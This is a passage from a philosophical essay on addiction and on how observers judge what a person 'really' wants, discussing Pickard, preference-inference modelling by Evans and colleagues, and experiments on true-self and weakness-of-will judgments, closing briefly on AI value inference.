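Robinson and Berridge could accept nearly all the reasons Pickard gives for why people use drugs and still say that they don't explain the hardest cases. They argue that if people took drugs mainly to relieve distress, relieving the distress should end the addiction, yet many relapse when they aren't distressed. This counts against relief as a general explanation, but Pickard doesn't offer it as one. She also argues that addicts use drugs voluntarily, because they act flexibly and often take a worthwhile alternative, as they do in the laboratory when offered money instead of drugs. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts are flexible, and cite their ingenuity in finding money and dealers, but they think "wanting"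 motivates this ingenuity, so flexible behaviour is consistent with both views.

Neither side has persuaded everyone who treats addicts. In November 2026, the psychiatrist Sally Satel announced a January 2027 book that draws on a year's work in a small Ohio town. In *Not a Disease*, Satel (2026) proposes that addiction is a symptom.

A more awkward question for Pickard is who decides what a person's own good is. She discusses the guitarist Keith Richards, who took several drugs a day for much of his life and said he never had a problem with drugs, only with the police. Pickard takes him to mean that the benefits of the drugs outweighed the harms for him. If he was right about his own good, then by her definition he wasn't addicted, even though he was at times physically dependent on heroin. But he could also have been in denial, and she thinks the only way to find out is to talk seriously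 with the person about what he values.

She accepts that Jake knows what he values. She says he ought to have different values for his own sake, and that the way to help him is to imagine another life with him and try it out bit by bit. That may well be good for Jake, but it is a judgment about what he should want. He currently wants cocaine, and Caplan would agree.

If Jake is telling the truth, his testimony refutes the claim that every addict secretly wants to quit. It can't show how many addicts are like him, because Maté and Pickard met people whose lives had gone badly enough to bring them to a clinic. Jake also can't be sure that he has given the real reason for his drug use, since the cocaine users who pressed the buttons were wrong even about what they had been doing all afternoon.

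The smoker may also have reasons he hasn't noticed. Suppose he looks forward to his evening cigarette mainly because it gives him ten minutes alone on the back step. If a drug removed his craving, he would still want to go outside, and his wife might learn more by suggesting that he go out without his cigarettes.

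## Experiments on how observers decide what someone wants

A smoker's wife, who has watched him for years, may disagree about what he wants with a tobacconist who sees him for a minute a day. The cause may be a difference in what they know or what they approve of, or it may be something about the smoker himself. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to separate these causes by inventing a person whose behavior can be read in two ways, changing the details, and asking participants what he wants.

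### A walk to the vegetarian cafe

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together, and illustrate it with examples about lunch. They built it because a program could predict a daily smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

Alice is taking the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe when she passes a donut shop and goes in. The shop has another branch closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a donut all along, she should have gone there. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the cafe that keeps her away from the donut shop.

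Both women discount the future along a hyperbola, as Ainslie thinks people do. The value of an action *a* with a delay of *d* steps is

EU(a, d) = U(a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′, d + 1)],

where U is what the action itself is worth, k is how steeply she discounts, and a′ is what she expects to do next. Alice is naive and assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she weighs them now. Beth is sophisticated. When she predicts a later choice, she sets d back to zero, because that is how she will see things once she gets there.

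Suppose that k is 1, that a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, and that lunch at the cafe is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 8 and the donut 2. At the start, the cafe is eight steps away and worth 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82 to Alice. The nearer donut shop, four steps away, is worth 0.67, and the one on her route to the cafe, five steps away, is worth 0.52, so she sets off for the cafe. But when she reaches the door of the shop on her route, the donut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the cafe, three steps further on, only 1.7, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same. If a detour around the shop adds two steps, the cafe is still worth 0.68 to her at the start, so she takes the detour. If it added three steps, she would go to the nearer donut shop instead.

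The program works backwards from the route. It considers a large number of possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, in which places they believe are open, in how steeply they discount, in whether they are naive or sophisticated, and in how often they choose at random. It then weighs each walker by how well she would explain the route:

P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker).

The program infers from Alice's route that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. Beth's route is harder to interpret if it also leads to a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed.

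None of this contradicts the theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, because Evans and his co-authors assume that walkers are roughly like people. For example, the hypotheses they give the program don't include a walker who hates everything she chooses.

### What the judges said

Evans and his co-authors then asked people to interpret the same routes. In one experiment, 120 participants saw the walker go straight to the vegetarian cafe on two other days, and learned that she knew the area. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's route or Beth's. They thought it most likely that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it, and less likely that the walker wanted a change, enjoyed long walks or simply preferred donuts.

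Another 71 participants saw one of the two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. One participant suggested that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". The program ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains these routes only if the walker's tastes fall within a narrow range.

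People can therefore read much the same walk as weakness or as ignorance, depending on what else they know about the walker. This may partly explain why the wife and the tobacconist disagree. She has seen the smoker throw away his cigarettes, while the tobacconist has only seen him buy more. But the two experiments also differed in method. One group chose among explanations that mentioned temptation, while the other had to think of temptation themselves.

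The third experiment is closest to the smoker's case. Fifty participants saw the walker make three trips. Two ended at the donut shop, and one, by Beth's long route, ended at the cafe. 54% of participants said she preferred the cafe, and the program gave the cafe a probability of 59%. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that people, like the program, base their judgments on more than what someone chooses most often.

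The paper is right that people don't simply count choices, or nearly everyone would have said donuts. But the 54% who chose the cafe were 27 of 50 people, close to an even split. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points, but the usual 95% margin for a sample this small is about 14. The true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 68%, so we can't tell whether most people would choose the cafe.

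The closeness of 54% and 59% is also less impressive than it looks, because 54% is the share of participants who named the cafe, while 59% is the program's confidence in it. If all 50 participants had been 59% confident in the cafe and had to name one place, all 50 would have named the cafe. They split instead, so different people must have read the same three walks differently, even though the walker was invented, had only a handful of places to eat and had no reason to lie.

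### The good self and the real self

Moral disagreement makes such cases harder. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes the philosopher Joshua Knobe on Mark Pierpont, a follower of the "ex-gay" movement. Knobe argued that people decide whether Pierpont's attraction to men or his religious resistance to it is the real Pierpont based on whether they think a gay life is worth living. The writer Noah Millman replied that the real Pierpont is the one in conflict, since both the desire and the resistance come from him.

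George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe tested this idea in experiments published in 2014. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes the most relevant one. Some participants read about a man who feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes, when he thinks it over, that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desires other men but concludes that homosexuality is wrong. All then said whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

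Liberals and conservatives read the same description of the man but disagreed about which side of his conflict was really him. Liberals tended to count the tolerant belief as part of his true self but not the intolerant one, and conservatives tended to do the reverse. They would have counted both beliefs if they identified the true self with reflection, as Frankfurt and Watson roughly do, and neither if they identified it with feeling.

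Other experiments in the series were about people who change. Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of them with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. One item was about alcoholism. When the person changed for the better, 65% of participants said the change came from the true self, meaning the deepest part of the person, and most of the others said it came from the surface self, meaning things learned from society. When the person changed for the worse, 35% said it came from the true self.

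The pattern was weaker for some other items. Participants were more likely to credit the true self when a boss became worse (59%) than when a boss became better (44%), although a rating scale gave the opposite result. Perhaps they thought bosses learn decency from other people. Answers about a romantic partner were nearly the same whether the partner became better or worse. When participants rated from 0 to 100 how far a change reflected the true self, they gave good changes 68 on average, bad changes 55, and neutral changes, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs, 46. So they thought bad conduct did reveal something about a person, and more than a taste in pets did.

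Political differences were slight in the original study but much larger in the repeat. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave an average of 6.1 to changes that suited liberal values and 4.9 to changes that suited conservative ones, such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.6 and the conservative changes 6.6. The conservatives' average for the liberal changes was still above the midpoint, but one of these changes was a greedy person becoming generous, which few conservatives would object to.

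FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Lee and Feldman's replication as the only one and counts it as a success. However, they left out the experiment about the man in conflict, partly because it involved religion. That experiment most resembles the smoker's case, because the man wants two things at once and hasn't yet changed.

Several critics have doubted whether people in other cultures think this way, and Strohminger replies to some of them in *'True self' Journal Club*. According to Lee and Feldman, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues have since adapted the experiments to study culture, as well as people with a low opinion of humanity, and found a consistent tendency to see the true self as good. But even if everyone believed that people are good deep down, those who disagree about what is good would still reach opposite conclusions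 about Pierpont.

### What a man values

The phrase "true self" may invite moral talk, and people might be more neutral if asked in plainer words what someone values. Knobe and Roedder had already asked the plainer question in 2009. In one version of their story, a man believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he lives among racists and shares their views, but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on that. In both versions, he wishes he could stop feeling the pull.

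On Watson's account, neither man values what he is pulled towards, because neither approves of it when he reflects. Participants agreed that the first man didn't value discrimination. But they tended to say that the second man did value equality, although he rejected it just as firmly. His case closely resembles Huckleberry Finn's, so the result supports the suspicion that readers of Twain's story are partly reporting what they think Huck should do.

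Newman and colleagues repeated this experiment and added a question about the man's true self. Participants' answers to that question statistically accounted for the difference between the two versions. People are also less willing to call a contented person happy if they think he is living badly, and judgments about the true self accounted for that difference too. In a final experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about the true self and measured the effect on participants' other judgments. They concluded that people's belief in a good true self causes these differences.

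Observers may therefore give less weight to the smoker's wish to be rid of his craving than Frankfurt would expect. If he had an equally strong and unwelcome urge to give money to beggars, many observers would probably say he was generous at heart.

### Addicts and their former selves

Families of addicts often say that they no longer recognise the person. One mother wrote that her son "was not the same person anymore". Earp, Skorburg and colleagues studied this reaction in six experiments with 3,620 Americans, reported in *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (2019).

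In the first experiment, participants read about Jim, a 27-year-old who plays the guitar and has either become addicted to drugs or recovered from addiction. They rated how much he had changed, from 0 (the same person as before) to 100 (a completely different person). The average was 74 for becoming addicted and 65 for recovering. But Earp and his co-authors used the same two stories in their second experiment, and both averages were close to 67. A larger repeat of the first experiment produced averages of 71 and 67, a difference that could be due to chance. So it is doubtful that people see becoming addicted as a bigger change than recovering when they know nothing else about the addict.

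The results were clearer when the stories made it explicit that Jim had become a better or worse person, for example a more or less reliable friend. In the fourth experiment, the researchers used five characters and also asked how far each had moved from his or her true self. The average rating was 81 out of 100 for characters who took up a recreational drug and became worse people, and 27 for those who gave one up and became better people.

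The last experiment compared this with Frankfurt's test. Participants read that a medicine had made Jim either a better or a worse person, and that he either had or hadn't wanted to become that sort of person. They put him 26 points further from his true self if he became worse than if he became better, and 14 points further if he hadn't wanted the change than if he had. So observers considered whether Jim endorsed the change, but gave more weight to whether they endorsed it themselves.

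Observers in these experiments would probably say that Frankfurt's willing addict has lost touch with who he really is. Jake, the cocaine user who told his doctor he didn't know who to be without the drug, would disagree. Earp and colleagues suggest that clinics could encourage patients by describing treatment as a way to recover their true selves. This might frighten a man like Jake more than it encouraged him, because he would never have known the self the clinic wanted him to recover.

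The experiments are less informative about our smoker because the researchers described people whose character had changed, whereas he may be just as honest and reliable as before he started smoking. Observers who see smoking as a vice may still side with his wish to quit, but those who see it only as a health risk have less moral reason to take sides.

### Who counts as weak-willed

Moral approval also affects whom people call weak-willed. Holton and Joshua May concluded that the ordinary notion of weakness of will has no single defining feature. They also found that people are less inclined to call someone weak-willed for acting on a desire against his own beliefs if they think the desire is good. Newman and his co-authors call this the weakness of will asymmetry.

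Two classmates of the student with the thesis chapter both judge that they should spend the evening writing, but one watches television instead and the other visits a lonely neighbour. By Holton's definition, both are weak-willed if they had resolved to resist exactly these temptations and had no good reason to reconsider. The experiments suggest that fewer people would call the second classmate weak-willed, and some might even say that her kindness overcame a selfish plan.

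People agree much more about typical cases. Sousa and Mauro (2015), in *The evaluative nature of the folk concepts of weakness and strength*, found that the great majority of participants applied "weakness of will" and "strength of will" to typical cases as traditional philosophical accounts predict. They suggest the two ideas are closely connected with blame and credit. On that view, someone who calls the smoker weak is partly blaming him.

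This makes an observer's judgment that someone is weak-willed poor evidence of what that person wants. If observers decide that a smoker really wants to quit because they themselves disapprove of smoking, calling him weak for smoking anyway only repeats that judgment.

### Why observers stop agreeing

The simplest explanation for disagreement is that the cues conflict and people have no agreed way of ranking them, so one observer trusts what the smoker says while another trusts what he buys. This fits the experiments with the walker, where the judges had only a few routes to judge from. If it is the whole explanation, observers should agree more as they learn more, and their politics shouldn't affect their judgments.

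But participants' politics did affect their judgments of the man in conflict, although they all had the same description of his feelings and beliefs. They may have filled in the missing details differently. A liberal might have assumed that the man's parents had frightened him into his belief, and a conservative that he had reached it through prayer. If so, they disagreed about his history, and a fuller description might bring their judgments closer. An experimenter could test this by describing the man's upbringing in detail.

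A moral explanation fits the political gap more directly, and may also apply to the walker. Many people think vegetables are better for you than donuts, so they may have said she wanted the cafe because they thought she ought to want it. An easy test would be to swap the two shops, so that a woman sets out for donuts, passes a vegetarian cafe, and goes in. If people were judging only by her route, they should say as often as before that she gave in to temptation. I expect fewer would, but this has yet to be tested.

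Observers may be justified in using their moral views to decide what someone really wants. If people are good deep down, the morally better of two conflicting desires is more likely to be the deeper one. Lee and Feldman asked participants how good they thought the average person's true self was. The average answer was 72 out of 100. But this belief was only weakly related to how participants judged particular people, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in their judgments even where the link was strongest. So either people don't apply the belief consistently, or something else explains most of the effect of moral views on their judgments.

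Another possibility is that when observers say what someone "really" wants, they partly mean what would be good for him. In that case, the liberal and the conservative disagree about sexual morality but may agree about the man's psychology. Researchers could ask both to bet on what he will do over the next year and whether he will later be glad of it. If they bet the same way, their disagreement about his true self makes no difference to what they predict about him.

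Millman's reply about Pierpont suggests a different explanation, that the man wants both things and there is no further fact about which he really wants. Experiments can't establish this, because people may disagree indefinitely even when there is a right answer, as they might about how a distant ancestor died. They may also agree on a question that has no right answer if they share habits of interpretation. But if well-informed observers with different moral values came to agree about such men, there would be less reason to think the question has no answer.

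These explanations can be true together, but they apply to our three people to different degrees. Most observers disapprove of smoking, so moral judgment probably makes them more likely to agree about the smoker. They share no moral view about writing a thesis chapter or cleaning a kitchen, so conflicting cues matter more for the student. It is harder to tell which explanation applies to the owner of the furniture shop, because none of these experiments was about a self-deceiver.

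### Whether shared judgment can still be an anchor

Armstrong proposed to start from the agreement among people's readings of one another, but it is unclear what to do when those readings differ. If a vote decided what people want, the walker would want the cafe, by 27 votes to 23, and another 50 voters could easily reverse the result. The man in conflict would want one thing in a liberal town and another in a conservative one, so what he wanted would change if he moved between them.

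Agreement about what someone wants can be just as troublesome. Suppose everyone in a town thinks homosexuality is wrong, including a man who is attracted to other men. If the true-self findings hold there, his neighbours will say that he really wants to be rid of the attraction, and so will he. In Armstrong's notation, E(H, K), E(J, K) and E(K, K) all match. His anchor would be as firm as possible, but the agreement would depend on a moral view that many people now reject. If everyone agrees that the smoker really wants to quit, they may have noticed something about him, or they may only share an opinion of smoking.

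Armstrong could try to use people's ability to interpret one another while removing the influence of their morals, but somebody would have to decide how much of that influence to remove. Even the judgment about drunk people that he offered as common sense may depend partly on disapproval of drunkenness.

People also think better of themselves than of others. Lee and Feldman's participants rated the goodness of their own true selves at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 for the average person's. We should therefore expect E(K, K) to be more flattering than E(H, K), especially when a person wants something that reflects badly on him.

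A defender of the anchor can answer that the disputed cases are few compared with the enormous number of judgments on which observers agree. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people can predict what strangers want, even in situations those strangers have never considered. He has never met the cousin of French president Emmanuel Macron, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. This is an example, not an experiment, but it would be hard to find anyone who disagreed.

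De Font-Reaulx explains this success by the way people's wants depend on one another. Someone who wants to avoid flu, and believes that a vaccine will help, will want the vaccine. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what the person thinks of the outcome for its own sake, and each Impact is the difference he expects it to make to something else he values. Suppose our smoker values good health at seventy 100 points more than illness, and believes that quitting would raise his chance of it from 50% to 75%. Quitting is then worth 100 × 0.25 = 25 to him for the sake of his health, and observers who know what he believes can agree on that much.

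They still have to estimate r, which here covers how much he would mind living without cigarettes. If r is −20, quitting is worth 5 to him overall and he wants to do it. If r is −30, quitting is worth −5 and he doesn't. Observers also disagree about whether a craving he disowns should count towards r. The method therefore narrows the dispute but doesn't end it. The defender is right that the disagreement is confined to certain cases, but unlike the scorpion case, which can be settled without a theory, these include the ones in which a doctor or a legislator most needs an answer.

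De Font-Reaulx also describes a man who values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. He leaves open whether an AI system should help this man smoke. Observers could disagree about that even if they agreed completely about what the man wants and believes.

Evans and his co-authors treated human judgment as the standard for their program, but they ended by calling for other standards. Their method has the advantage of not having to settle on one reading. A program that gives one reading a 59% probability can still take the other into account and look for actions that make sense on both. If an assistant is unsure whether the smoker wants to quit, it can ask him before it reorders his cigarettes. Answering would take a contented smoker a few seconds, and it would give a man who wanted to stop a chance to say no.
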